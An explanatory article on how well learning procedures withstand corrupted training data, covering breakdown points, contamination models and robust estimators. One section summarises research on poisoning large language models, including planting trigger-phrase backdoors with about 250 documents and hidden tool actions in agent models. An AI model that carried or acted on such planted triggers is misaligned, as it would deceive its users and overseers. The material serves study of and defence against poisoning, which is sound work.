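# Measuring and comparing how well learners withstand corrupted training data

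## How a few corrupted examples can mislead a learner

Robustness to corrupted training data is the degree to which a learning procedure keeps giving good answers after someone has tampered with part of its training data. Statisticians began to study it around 1960, with faulty measurements in mind, and computer scientists followed in the 1980s. Corrupted data became a security problem once spam filters, virus detectors and network monitors started to train on messages and traffic that outsiders can send. Security researchers call such tampering "data poisoning". One wrong value among thousands can ruin some procedures, while others still give a usable answer when nearly half the data are wrong.

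Suppose ten temperature sensors in one room report 17.8, 18.6, 19.1, 19.5, 19.9, 20.0, 20.4, 21.0, 21.5 and 22.2 degrees. Their mean is 20 and their median, halfway between the two middle readings, is 19.95. An attacker takes over the sensor that reads 20.0 and makes it report 1,000. The mean jumps to 118, while the median moves only to 20.15. If the attacker had chosen a million instead, the mean would have passed 100,000 and the median would still be 20.15. No change to any single reading can push the median of these ten outside the range from 19.7 to 20.2. Nelson's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), credits David Wagner with pointing out in 2004 that common ways of pooling sensor readings, including the mean, are vulnerable to a single corrupted reading.

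The 1,000 would survive a popular filter that discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean before averaging. The false reading raises the standard deviation to about 310, so it lies only 2.85 standard deviations from the new mean, and no value among ten readings can lie further out than that. The lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) make the more general point that outliers are hard to recognise without an estimate that is already somewhat robust, and that several outliers can mask one another. An attacker who expects a filter can also choose a less extreme value. A false report of 25 degrees looks like a reading from a warm corner of the room, and it still moves the mean by half a degree.

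### What a learner is

The mean and the median are both learners. A learner is a procedure, written as a function H, that takes a training set D and returns an output H(D). If the output is a number or a list of numbers describing the source of the data, statisticians call the learner an estimator. Other learners return a predictor, which is a rule f that takes a new input x and returns a guess at the corresponding value y. When y is one of a few labels, such as "spam" and "legitimate", the predictor is called a classifier.

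The theory treats clean examples as independent draws from a probability distribution, which fixes how likely each possible example is. This is the clean distribution. The learner never has access to it, only to a sample, yet people judge the result by how well it does on the distribution as a whole. For that they need a loss, a number L(y, f(x)) that says how bad it is to predict f(x) when the truth is y. The average loss over the whole distribution is the risk of f. Since nobody can compute the risk without knowing the distribution, most learners minimise the average loss on the n training examples instead,

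(1/n) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))],

and hope that the two are close. This is empirical risk minimisation, and a great deal of machine learning is some version of it. The hope rests on the assumption that the training data and the later data come from the same distribution. An attacker who can write to the training set breaks that assumption on purpose.

Both answers in the sensor example come from this recipe. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the readings, and the median has the smallest total absolute distance. With the false 1,000 in the data, a guess of 20 has a total squared loss of about 960,400, nearly all of it from the false reading. Moving the guess to 118 increases the loss on all nine accurate sensors but lowers the total to about 864,400. Under absolute loss, the same move would raise the total from 990 to 1,764. The learner followed its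 definition exactly, so the damage came from the choice of loss.

Nelson separates the model from the procedure for this reason. A model in which the readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an unknown centre is compatible with using either the mean or the median, since both settle on the right centre when the data are clean.

A classifier can go wrong in the same way, less visibly. SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores. Nelson and his colleagues sent it emails filled with ordinary vocabulary. The filter was trained on these emails as spam, so it began to count ordinary words as evidence of spam. Most words are rare, so a few attack messages can outweigh the uncorrupted evidence about them, and each message can affect thousands of words at once. In an idealised attack covering the victim's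 whole vocabulary, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 training messages (1% of the total) made the filter misclassify more than 95% of legitimate mail. A more realistic attack, using a word list from Usenet discussion groups, still made it misclassify 19% of legitimate mail.

### Sampling error and bias

Even uncorrupted data give a slightly wrong answer, because a sample never matches its distribution exactly. This is called sampling error. The sensors above have a spread (standard deviation) of about 1.3 degrees, and the typical error of their mean is that spread divided by the square root of the number of sensors, which is 0.42 degrees with ten sensors and 0.04 with a thousand. With enough data, this error can be made as small as needed.

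Corruption behaves differently. Write ε for the corruption fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, μ for the true mean and z for the value the attacker inserts. However large the sample, the mean settles at

(1 − ε)μ + εz,

which misses the truth by ε(z − μ). With ε = 0.1, μ = 20 and z = 1,000 the answer is 118 again, and it is 118 with ten sensors or ten million, provided the attacker holds a tenth of them. An error that stays when the sample grows is a bias. Collecting more data from the same exposed source does nothing about it.

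False readings bias the median too. If a tenth of the readings are false and all of them are high, the median is the value below which 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the correct readings lie. For normally distributed readings with this spread, that is a shift of under 0.2 degrees, and no choice of false values makes it larger. But on clean normal data, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so the median needs about 57% more sensors for the same precision. Most work on robust procedures aims for a better tradeoff between resistance to false values and precision on clean data.

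### Why the corrupted share needs a limit, and why the worst case

No learning procedure can withstand an attacker without limits. If an attacker controls five of the ten sensors and makes them report values scattered around 60, while the other five report values near 20, nothing in the data shows which five are correct. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, find the same limit for labelled examples, since at an error rate of one half the labels are no more informative than flips of a fair coin. *Learning from Untrusted Data* relaxes the goal for data of which a large share is arbitrary, allowing the learner to return a short list of answers, one of them close to the truth. A learner that must give a single answer needs a majority of the data to be uncorrupted, and often a good deal more than that. Nelson also gives a practical reason to limit the attacker, because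 studying an all-powerful one reveals little about how a system would fare against real attackers and makes learning look more hopeless than it is. The analyst therefore has to assume a value for ε and defend it.

Researchers usually let the attacker do anything within the limit. Angluin and Laird's model of random classification noise is milder: each label flips independently with some fixed probability below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this noise as benign, since it affects all examples alike, and notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to it. Real corruption is rarely so uniform. Kearns and Li argue that errors in a working computer system may be rare, but that when hardware or a transmission line does fail, it can corrupt the data unpredictably. The case for allowing arbitrary corruption is even stronger when the opponent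 is human. Nelson assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic secrets.

A guarantee against the worst case covers every milder case with the same corruption fraction, including unknown ones. But it can be too pessimistic, and may lead a designer to defend against an attack that no one could carry out. Nelson therefore analysed several attackers for each system, from one who knows everything to one with realistic knowledge and resources.

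### Where the idea came from

Statisticians had long known that real measurements contain more extreme values than the normal distribution allows, but according to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, they had not appreciated how few it takes to upset a standard method. John Tukey showed this in 1960 by mixing a normal distribution with a small share of values from another normal distribution three times as wide. These values are not gross errors, and most would pass unnoticed. The survey *Robust Estimation* reports that when a tenth of the data come from the wider distribution, the mean's efficiency (its precision relative to the best estimator for those data) drops to about 70%, and it loses its advantage over the median. Stigler (2010) recalls the example that made Tukey's paper famous, in which the standard deviation measures spread better than the average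 absolute deviation on clean normal data, but 0.8% contamination is enough to reverse the ranking.

Tukey had found the problem but left the theory to others. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), Huber defined a neighbourhood of contaminated distributions around the normal one and looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance in it. These estimators lie between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls this the founding paper of the stability theory of statistical procedures. Hampel's 1968 thesis contributed two measures that recur throughout the subject. The influence function gives the rate at which an estimate changes when one adds a vanishing amount of data at a chosen point. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make the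 estimate useless. Huber compared them to how much a bridge gives under a tiny load and how heavy a load brings it down.

Learning theorists took up the question separately. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning in which every example was correct, and a year later he let an adversary supply some of them. His results led him to suspect that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li largely confirmed this in the 1993 journal version of their paper. They showed that an attacker who controls 9.1% of the examples (0.1 divided by 1.1) can in general prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error below 10% for every clean distribution. They also showed that for some problems, fast and simple algorithms tolerate as much corruption as any algorithm could.

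The security work began with practical systems. Around 2005 Nelson and others at Berkeley built a detector for email viruses, and he later admitted that they had never considered that its training data might be contaminated. He then published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010) with Marco Barreno, Anthony Joseph, Doug Tygar and other colleagues. These papers sort attacks by what the attacker can influence and what the attacker wants. The group called attacks on the training data causative and attacks that only probe a finished model exploratory.

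### Comparing learners by robustness

Nelson's 2010 thesis applied the statistical tools to this setting. He observed that people usually chose a learner based on the structure of their data and on the learner's speed and expected accuracy, which was often measured on a fixed data set. He proposed that when comparing learners, designers of systems that might be attacked should also prefer those with a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. Few learning systems at the time had been designed that way.

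Tests of a monitor for attacks that flood a network with traffic showed that the choice of learning method affects how much harm corrupted data can do. The monitor learned what normal traffic looks like by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A few extreme values can change those directions substantially. An attacker who saw the traffic on only one link, and added enough junk to raise its average volume by 10%, increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%. A version that used a robust form of the same analysis missed about half as many attacks, but did slightly worse than the original on clean traffic.

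That experiment supports the use of robust methods, but it does not show that the two measures rank learners correctly, since Nelson compared the monitors by attacking them. Two numbers also may not be enough. The influence function describes the effect of a vanishing amount of corruption and the breakdown point describes total failure, but a designer who expects 3% of the data to be bad needs to know how the learner behaves at 3%. Huber, who helped to found the field, thought it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use uncritically a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%. Tukey held that it hardly matters which robust method one uses, so long as one uses some. He advised running it next to the classical method and thinking hard when the two disagree. This advice is sensible for measurement errors but less reassuring against an opponent who knows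 which method is in use and can look for the corruption that harms it most.

Someone choosing a learner for data that others can tamper with therefore has several questions to answer in order. The order matters because the first answer sets the ε used in the later questions, and a learner that fails outright at that ε needs no finer measurement.

1. What can the attacker change, how much of it, and with what knowledge?
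2. At what corruption fraction does each candidate learner become useless, and what counts as useless for this task?
3. Below that fraction, how large an error can the attacker cause?
4. How far is that error from the smallest that any learner could guarantee?
5. If one particular prediction matters more than the average, how many training examples would the attacker have to change to alter it?
6. Where no proof covers the learner, how much damage do simulated attacks do?
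7. What does each candidate cost in precision on clean data and in computing time, and is the protection worth it?

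## Stating what the attacker may change

A corruption fraction means little until the analyst states how the attacker may use it. With 1,000 training examples and a corruption fraction of ε = 0.05, one attacker overwrites about fifty examples chosen at random, while another reads all 1,000 first and overwrites the fifty whose replacement does the most harm. Statisticians and learning theorists have defined several such attackers, and a guarantee against one does not necessarily hold against another.

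### The contamination models

The oldest is Huber contamination. Each example is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q is whatever distribution the attacker likes. In effect, a coin that lands heads with probability ε decides whether the next example will be a bad one. The attacker fixes Q before the sample exists and cannot adjust it afterwards. Theorists call such an attacker oblivious, and one who sees the data first adaptive.

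Malicious noise, which Valiant proposed and Kearns and Li analysed, also uses a coin flip to decide which examples the attacker may corrupt, but it lets the attacker react to the data. The examples arrive one at a time. Whenever the coin lands heads, the attacker supplies any example it chooses, knowing only what came before. In a stronger version, the attacker sees the complete sample and the positions it may corrupt before choosing any examples.

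In all of these cases, clean examples are removed at random by the coin, not chosen by the attacker. The remaining examples are still a fair sample from P, only smaller, and the attacker has in effect just added to it. Addition-only corruption makes this explicit. It starts with (1 − ε)n clean examples, the attacker inspects them and adds εn of its own, and a shuffle hides which are which.

Theorists use total variation distance to describe an attacker who can also delete. The distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It also equals the smallest share of one distribution that must be moved to turn it into the other. Suppose a mailbox normally receives 60% personal mail, 30% advertising and 10% fraud, while the training data contain 60%, 35% and 5%. The distance is 0.05. An attacker with a total variation budget of ε may replace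 P with any distribution within distance ε, again before sampling. Every Huber attack with fraction ε fits within that budget. The mailbox shift is not a Huber attack with ε = 0.05, because Huber's mixture keeps at least 95% of the original fraud, which would leave fraud as at least 9.5% of the mail.

Under strong contamination, an adaptive attacker sees the whole clean sample and chooses which fraction ε of the examples to replace. Learning theorists study nearly the same model under the name nasty noise, except that the number of replacements is random and follows a binomial distribution.

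Even the median can shift noticeably further when the attacker can choose which readings to delete. In the sensor example, with a spread of 1.3 degrees and ε = 0.1, false high readings could shift the median by at most 0.18 degrees in a large sample. An attacker who can also choose which readings to replace swaps the lowest tenth for high ones. The median then moves to the 60th percentile of the original correct readings, a shift of 0.33 degrees.

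The last restriction is on which part of an example the attacker can change. Under label-only corruption, the attacker can change up to a fraction ε of the labels but none of the inputs. A hired annotator who labels pictures that someone else selected is in this position. The oblivious form is called agnostic noise, and the adaptive form is called nasty classification noise.

| Model | Who picks the corrupted examples | What the attacker has seen | Can the attacker remove chosen clean data? |
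|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Chance | The clean distribution, but no sample | No |
| Malicious noise | Chance | All earlier examples | No |
| Strong malicious noise | Chance | The whole sample and the picked positions | No |
| Addition-only, adaptive | Nobody: the attacker adds new ones | The whole clean sample | No |
| Total variation shift | The attacker, by reshaping the distribution | The clean distribution, but no sample | Yes |
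| Strong contamination | The attacker | The whole clean sample | Yes |
| Label-only | The attacker | Nothing or the whole sample, depending on the version | Labels yes, inputs no |

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) covers all of these models with one definition. It assigns a weight to every possible change of one example into another and requires the average weight over the sample to be at most 1. If every change has weight 1/ε, the attacker can change a fraction ε of the examples, which is strong contamination. If changes to inputs have infinite weight, the attacker can corrupt only the labels. The definition also covers attackers that fit no named model. For example, if changing a label has weight 10 and forging a complete record has weight 50, the attacker can change 10% of the labels, forge 2% of the records, or combine smaller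 amounts of both.

### Turning access into ε

Analysts usually know who can write to the training data and must calculate ε from that. Suppose a company buys data from 40 suppliers and fears that three are dishonest. If those three provide 12% of the rows, ε is 0.12. The share of suppliers, 3/40 or 0.075, would be correct only if training gave every supplier equal weight regardless of size. An analyst who cannot tell which three to suspect should use the combined share of the three that provide the most rows.

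Additions change the denominator. An attacker who adds 100 rows to 900 clean ones controls 100 of 1,000, so ε is 0.10 and not 100/900. In general, m added rows among n clean ones give

ε = m/(n + m).

The relevant ε is the share of bad rows in the data that reaches the learner. If a training set has 900 clean rows and 100 bad ones, ε starts at 0.10. But if a third of the clean rows are duplicates that the preparation step deletes, and the attacker has made every bad row different, the learner receives 600 clean rows and 100 bad ones, and ε rises to 0.14.

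Some learners also build several training examples out of one record. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) study the task of learning how a system's state depends on its previous state. The learner trains on pairs of consecutive observations, so one corrupted observation spoils up to two pairs, the one it ends and the one it begins. If 50 of 1,000 observations are bad, up to 100 of the 999 pairs are bad, and a guarantee stated for pairs must hold at ε = 0.10. If a forecaster predicts each value from the previous seven, one bad value can spoil up to eight examples. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi prove their error bound for another kind of attacker. The corrupted positions are independent of the data, but the attacker may choose the false values after seeing the clean ones. This model might fit a sensor network with random break-ins.

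Models also differ in whether the number of bad examples is fixed or random. It is random in Huber's model and under malicious noise, where 1,000 examples with ε = 0.05 contain 50 bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. Roughly one training set in fifty will contain 65 or more, so someone applying a theorem about a fixed share to such data should set ε at about 0.065. With 100,000 examples the standard deviation is 69 around a mean of 5,000, and the distinction hardly matters.

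### When the models are interchangeable

Blanc and Valiant show that an analyst can, in principle, ignore one difference between these models, whether the attacker sees the sample. Seeing it gives the attacker no lasting advantage, whatever kind of change the attacker can make, provided the learner can collect more data and throw most of it away. If a learner works on n examples against an oblivious attacker, it can handle an adaptive one by collecting a larger sample of m examples, which the attacker corrupts, and then running on n of them drawn at random.

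A small example shows why this should work. Let the clean data be tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and let ε be one half. An adaptive attacker counts the tosses and changes every instance of the rarer value to the more common one, so the sample ends up all zeros or all ones, each half the time. An oblivious attacker who commits to a single distribution cannot reproduce that pattern, but one who first chooses at random between "always 0" and "always 1" can. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after random subsampling, every adaptive attack is nearly indistinguishable from a random choice among oblivious attacks, and a learner that withstands each oblivious attack also withstands a random choice among them.

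The cost is the number m, which their proof puts at the order of

n⁴ (ln d)² / α⁴,

where α is the extra probability of failure that the analyst accepts and d is the number of different values an attacker could give to one example (2 if all the attacker can do is flip a yes-or-no label). For a learner that needs 1,000 examples, n⁴ alone is a trillion. Read in the other direction, the owner of a million rows could feed the learner only about thirty of them, before constants. Part of this cost is unavoidable. Consider estimating how many different values a source produces, when it produces them all equally often and there are at most k. About √k examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the attacker must decide in advance what to delete, but the task takes about k if the attacker can look first. With k = 10,000 that is the difference between a hundred examples and ten thousand.

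Based on their theorem, Blanc and Valiant advise an analyst who cannot tell which model applies to try subsampling, and not to expect much protection from keeping the data set secret. The advice about secrecy seems sound as a default, but subsampling needs to be tested, because the proof gives no guarantee at practical ratios of data set size to subsample size.

#### Adding against replacing

The equivalence concerns what the attacker has seen, so it leaves open whether an attacker who chooses which examples to replace is worse than one who can replace only randomly selected ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* by Blanc, Huang, Malkin and Servedio studies this question. With unlimited computing time, the difference is at most a constant factor in the error, because a brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most examples achieves an error proportional to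 ε in both cases. The paper therefore considers learners that finish in reasonable time, meaning time polynomial in the size of the problem.

Malicious noise and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for a learner that has to work for any input distribution. If some efficient learner reaches error α under malicious noise at rate ε, then another efficient learner reaches error 1.01(α(1 − ε) + ε) under nasty noise at the same rate. For example, an error of 6% at ε = 0.05 becomes about 10.8%. The proof uses the fact that deleting clean examples has the same effect as drawing the inputs from a different distribution, and the learner must already work for any distribution. Malicious noise covers the examples the attacker adds, and Blanc and Valiant's theorem accounts for the nasty attacker's ability to see the sample.

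That argument breaks down when the designer has built the learner for one known input distribution, and here the gap can be as wide as one likes. For any number r, say a thousand, there is a learning problem that an efficient learner solves to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate ε, while no efficient learner gets even 51% of the labels right under nasty noise at rate ε/r. (The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, as most of cryptography does.)

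The problem behind this result contains a hidden key. The labels of some inputs encode the key as a codeword, with many inputs repeating each bit. The labels of the remaining inputs look random to anyone who cannot recover the key from the codeword. A malicious attacker can only contradict a bit, by adding the same input with the opposite label. The learner then receives both labels and treats that bit as unknown, and the code tolerates many unknown bits. A nasty attacker can overwrite the bit, leaving no sign of the change. Since the codewords consist mostly of zeros, a small budget is enough to change the few ones to zeros, which leaves only zeros whatever the key. This problem would not arise in practice, but it shows that a tolerance proved under malicious noise for, say, uniformly distributed inputs does not by itself imply any tolerance of strong contamination.

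Many ordinary learners avoid the gap because contradictory examples do not affect them. The four researchers define a learner as having this property if adding the pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) to the training set, for any input x, leaves its output unchanged. Learners that rely only on averages of the form "some function of x, times the label" have it, since the two terms cancel. So does a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, because the pair adds one mistake to every classifier's total. Logistic regression does not, since its loss on the pair is smallest when the classifier gives both labels equal probability at x, and adding the pair pulls the fit in that direction.

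An efficient learner that ignores contradictory examples and tolerates malicious noise at rate ε can be converted into an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below ε/2, with almost the same error. The rate halves because an attacker who can only add examples needs two to imitate one replacement, one to cancel the original by contradicting it and one to serve as the new example. For instance, a learner that tolerates 10% malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates just under 5% nasty noise. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no general conversion can preserve more than half the tolerated rate.

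#### Clean inputs in regression

One might expect a large gain from knowing that the attacker can reach only the labels. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, worked out the gain for linear regression, where the label is a number that depends on p normally distributed inputs plus noise of size σ. Under Huber contamination of both inputs and labels, the best possible error in the coefficients is of the order

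σ(√(p/n) + ε),

and the second term stays however much data one collects. With clean inputs, ε shrinks to ε/√(log(nε²/p + e)), so the error does go to zero in the end.

With a single input, the optimal method discards every example whose input is small and runs a median-based regression on the rest. This works because a false label does less damage to the estimated slope at a large input, and the attacker cannot fake large inputs. But the improvement grows slowly with more data. At ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples per input variable, the logarithm reduces the second term by a factor of about 2.2, and a hundred times more data raises that factor only to 3.0. With many inputs, the optimal method has to search through every direction in the data, which is infeasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence, though not a proof covering every algorithm, that no method with a reasonable running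 time does better than the old rate. Trustworthy inputs alone are therefore not a reason to expect a smaller ε-term with high-dimensional data, though they do make simpler algorithms sufficient.

The attacker's knowledge matters more here than which column they can change. If the false labels are independent of the inputs, a learner can recover the coefficients with enough data, even when ε is close to 1. A meter that fails at random does much less harm than a person who looks at each row before deciding what to falsify.

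### Whether a fraction is the right budget

All the threat models so far measure the attacker's budget as a share of the data. That may be the wrong unit for large language models, which learn to continue text by training on billions of documents. Even a share as small as 0.1%, which earlier poisoning experiments used, gives the attacker 260 million tokens (word fragments) in a training set of 260 billion.

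*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative, a fixed number of documents. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

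The aim was to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

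The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than twenty times smaller. Because the experiment tested only a few document counts, the number required could have grown somewhat with model size, between 100 and 250, without changing the final outcomes. The training curves on Anthropic's page about the study suggest that it did not grow. The effect set in after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model and after 100 to 125 in the two largest.

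Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In the first, they planted a trigger in an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples seen so far predicted the attack's success at every share. In the second, they fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

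The study has considerable limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and does little harm. The team did not put the poisoned models through the later training stages that turn a raw model into a product. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also points out that getting pages into the training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of pages needed, since someone with one guaranteed page could make it longer.

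Follow-up work in 2026 supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that the same number is enough in every setting. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden actions in a model that operates software tools. Attacks with too few poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and once there were enough poisoned examples, adding clean ones gave no protection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked poisoned models through later training on clean data. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the trigger still worked on about 20% of prompts when the model had 32 attempts at each. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. This is a reason not to assume that the figure of 250 applies to harder behaviours, although each setting had only one run, and a lower share of a given body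 of text also means fewer poisoned documents.

The effect of attacks that shift a model's preferences grows more gradually with the share of poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned comments in public discussions raised the rate at which a 65-million-parameter model preferred the attacker's favoured option by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when they made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training data. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed over half of the largest shift in this model and more than 85% of the effect in models ten to twenty times larger.

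The fraction of corrupted data remains the natural unit for damage to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted increasing fractions ε of the training text and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cε^a. They show that a should be 2 for a smooth learner at its optimum, because the corruption moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss, which is flat at its lowest point, rises with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and drifted with model size and training time, so a curve fitted to a small model may not predict the damage to a large one. In a simplified model whose data contain many extreme values, the exponent also depends on the amount of data. In one case, it is 2/3 when data are scarce relative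 to the number of parameters and 3/2 when they are plentiful, so at ε = 0.01, ε^a is about 0.046 and 0.001 respectively.

The two kinds of result are compatible, and the rare words in the SpamBayes attack suggest why. A trigger phrase occurs in practically no clean documents, so the attacker supplies nearly all the examples that contain it, and adding clean text does not counter them. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. A bound on average error cannot rule out such a backdoor, because inputs with the trigger carry almost no weight in the average.

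An analyst who trains on data from the open web should therefore state two budgets, a share ε of the data for average error and a number of examples for targeted corruption. For the largest model in the 2025 experiments, a share of 0.1% would correspond to about 155,000 documents of the poisoned length, but the attack needed no more than 250.

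## Finding the breakdown point

Once an analyst has chosen ε, they can discard every learner that an attacker controlling that share of the data can make useless. For an estimate that can take any value, such as a mean or a slope, statisticians take "useless" to mean that the attacker can push the estimate as far as they like from its value on clean data. Classifiers need another criterion, because a classifier can fail completely while all its parameters stay small.

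### Definitions for distributions and for samples

Hampel's original definition of the breakdown point concerns unlimited data. Write T(P) for the value an estimator settles on when its data come from the distribution P. The breakdown point of T at P is the smallest ε for which

sup |T(Q) − T(P)| = ∞,

where Q ranges over the distributions that the attacker can put in place of P with a budget of ε, and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, express the budget as a distance between distributions, and total variation distance meets their conditions.

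In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published a version for a sample of n points, in two forms. Under replacement, the attacker overwrites k of the n points, and the breakdown point is the smallest k/n that lets the estimate move without limit. Under addition, the attacker adds m points to n clean ones, and the breakdown point is the smallest m/(n + m) that does so. One bad value can move the mean by any amount, so the mean of the ten temperature sensors' readings has a breakdown point of 1/10 under replacement and 1/11 under addition. The median of the ten readings fails when the attacker replaces five or adds ten, so its breakdown point is 1/2 in both forms.

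*Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) notes that some statisticians prefer replacement because it resembles real contamination more closely. Addition is the better match for text scraped from the web, where outsiders can add pages but seldom alter other people's. The choice rarely determines which estimator compares better, since a 2001 result cited in *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) relates the two breakdown points.

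### Values for common averages

To break the median, the attacker must control the middle of the sorted list, which requires corrupting ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ of the n points (the brackets mean rounding down). *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) proves that a robust average of data points that are themselves distributions has the same breakdown point, (n + 1)/(2n) for odd n.

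A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest. With 1,000 points and 10% trimmed from each end, an attacker who replaces 100 points with enormous values has no lasting effect, because trimming removes them all. Replacing 101 points leaves one enormous value among the 800 being averaged, and the attacker can make the average arbitrarily large by increasing that value. The breakdown point is therefore 10.1%, and in general it is just above the share trimmed from each end.

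Huber's estimator also has a breakdown point of one half, but for a different reason. Each point pulls the estimate towards itself with a force that grows with distance up to a cap c. If m of the n points are bad, they pull with a total force of at most mc. Once the estimate is far from the clean points, they pull back with (n − m)c, which is the larger force as long as they are the majority. "Redescending" estimators ignore gross errors altogether by letting the force fall back to zero for very distant points. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) reports Huber's 1984 finding that their breakdown point depends on the data and is generally below one half. The reason is that a tight cluster of bad points can hold the estimate once it gets there, because the clean points are then too distant to pull.

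Median-of-means splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Statisticians like it because it gives precise estimates even when clean data contain many extreme values, but it resists an attacker much less well than an ordinary median. With 1,000 points in 50 blocks of 20, a single bad point ruins the average of its block. Ruining 25 of the 50 averages is enough to ruin their median, which is usually calculated as the midpoint of the middle two values. An attacker therefore needs only one bad point in each of 25 blocks, so the breakdown point is 2.5%. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, require at least twice as many blocks as outliers. This example has exactly twice as many, and the estimate already fails.

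Shuffling the data after the attacker has finished helps only a little. A random block of 20 contains at least one bad point with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²⁰, which reaches one half at ε = 3.4%. Using more blocks helps more, but with 1,000 blocks of one point each, the method is just the median.

### Why no reasonable estimator of a centre exceeds one half

An estimator is translation-equivariant if adding a constant c to every data point adds c to the estimate. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every reading, so the estimate also rises by 273.15. A translation-equivariant estimator has a breakdown point of at most one half.

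Take a clean sample of n = 2k points and any number c, and consider two corrupted samples:

A = {x₁, …, xₖ, x₁ + c, …, xₖ + c}

B = {x₁ − c, …, xₖ − c, x₁, …, xₖ}

Both contain the clean points x₁ to xₖ, so the attacker can produce either one by replacing half of the data. B is A with c subtracted from every point, so the two estimates differ by exactly c, and at least one of them is c/2 or more from the estimate on clean data. Since c can be as large as the attacker likes, the estimator breaks down. For odd n the same argument works with (n + 1)/2 replacements, the number that breaks the median. So no translation-equivariant estimator of a centre has a higher breakdown point than the median.

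Without the equivariance condition, a useless estimator can have the highest possible breakdown point, which is 1. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 20 degrees is one example. Excluding constant estimators does not solve the problem. Davies and Gather construct a regression estimator that computes the ordinary least-squares slope and clips it to the range from −n to n, where n is the sample size. In a large enough clean sample the clipping has no effect, so the estimator converges to the correct slope. An attacker can never push the slope outside that range, so the breakdown point is again 1. Yet with n = 1,000, one bad point can still move the slope from 2 to 1,000. Davies and Gather conclude that breakdown points are useful for comparison only among equivariant estimators, and they know of no other kind of condition that keeps the highest breakdown point below 1.

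They also consider the link between equivariance and the limit of one half fragile, because the proof requires an exact shifted copy of the clean points. If one copied value is off by 0.01, one can define a translation-equivariant estimator that survives that particular sample. This matters for accidental errors, which will hardly ever form an exact copy, but an attacker who has seen the data can make one on purpose.

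### Regression and leverage points

In linear regression, the learner fits coefficients β so that x·β is close to the label y. Least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n, like the mean, since one false label can move the fit arbitrarily far. Two common remedies limit the effect of large label errors. Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of |y − x·β|, and Huber's loss squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size. Both still fail if a single input x is badly wrong.

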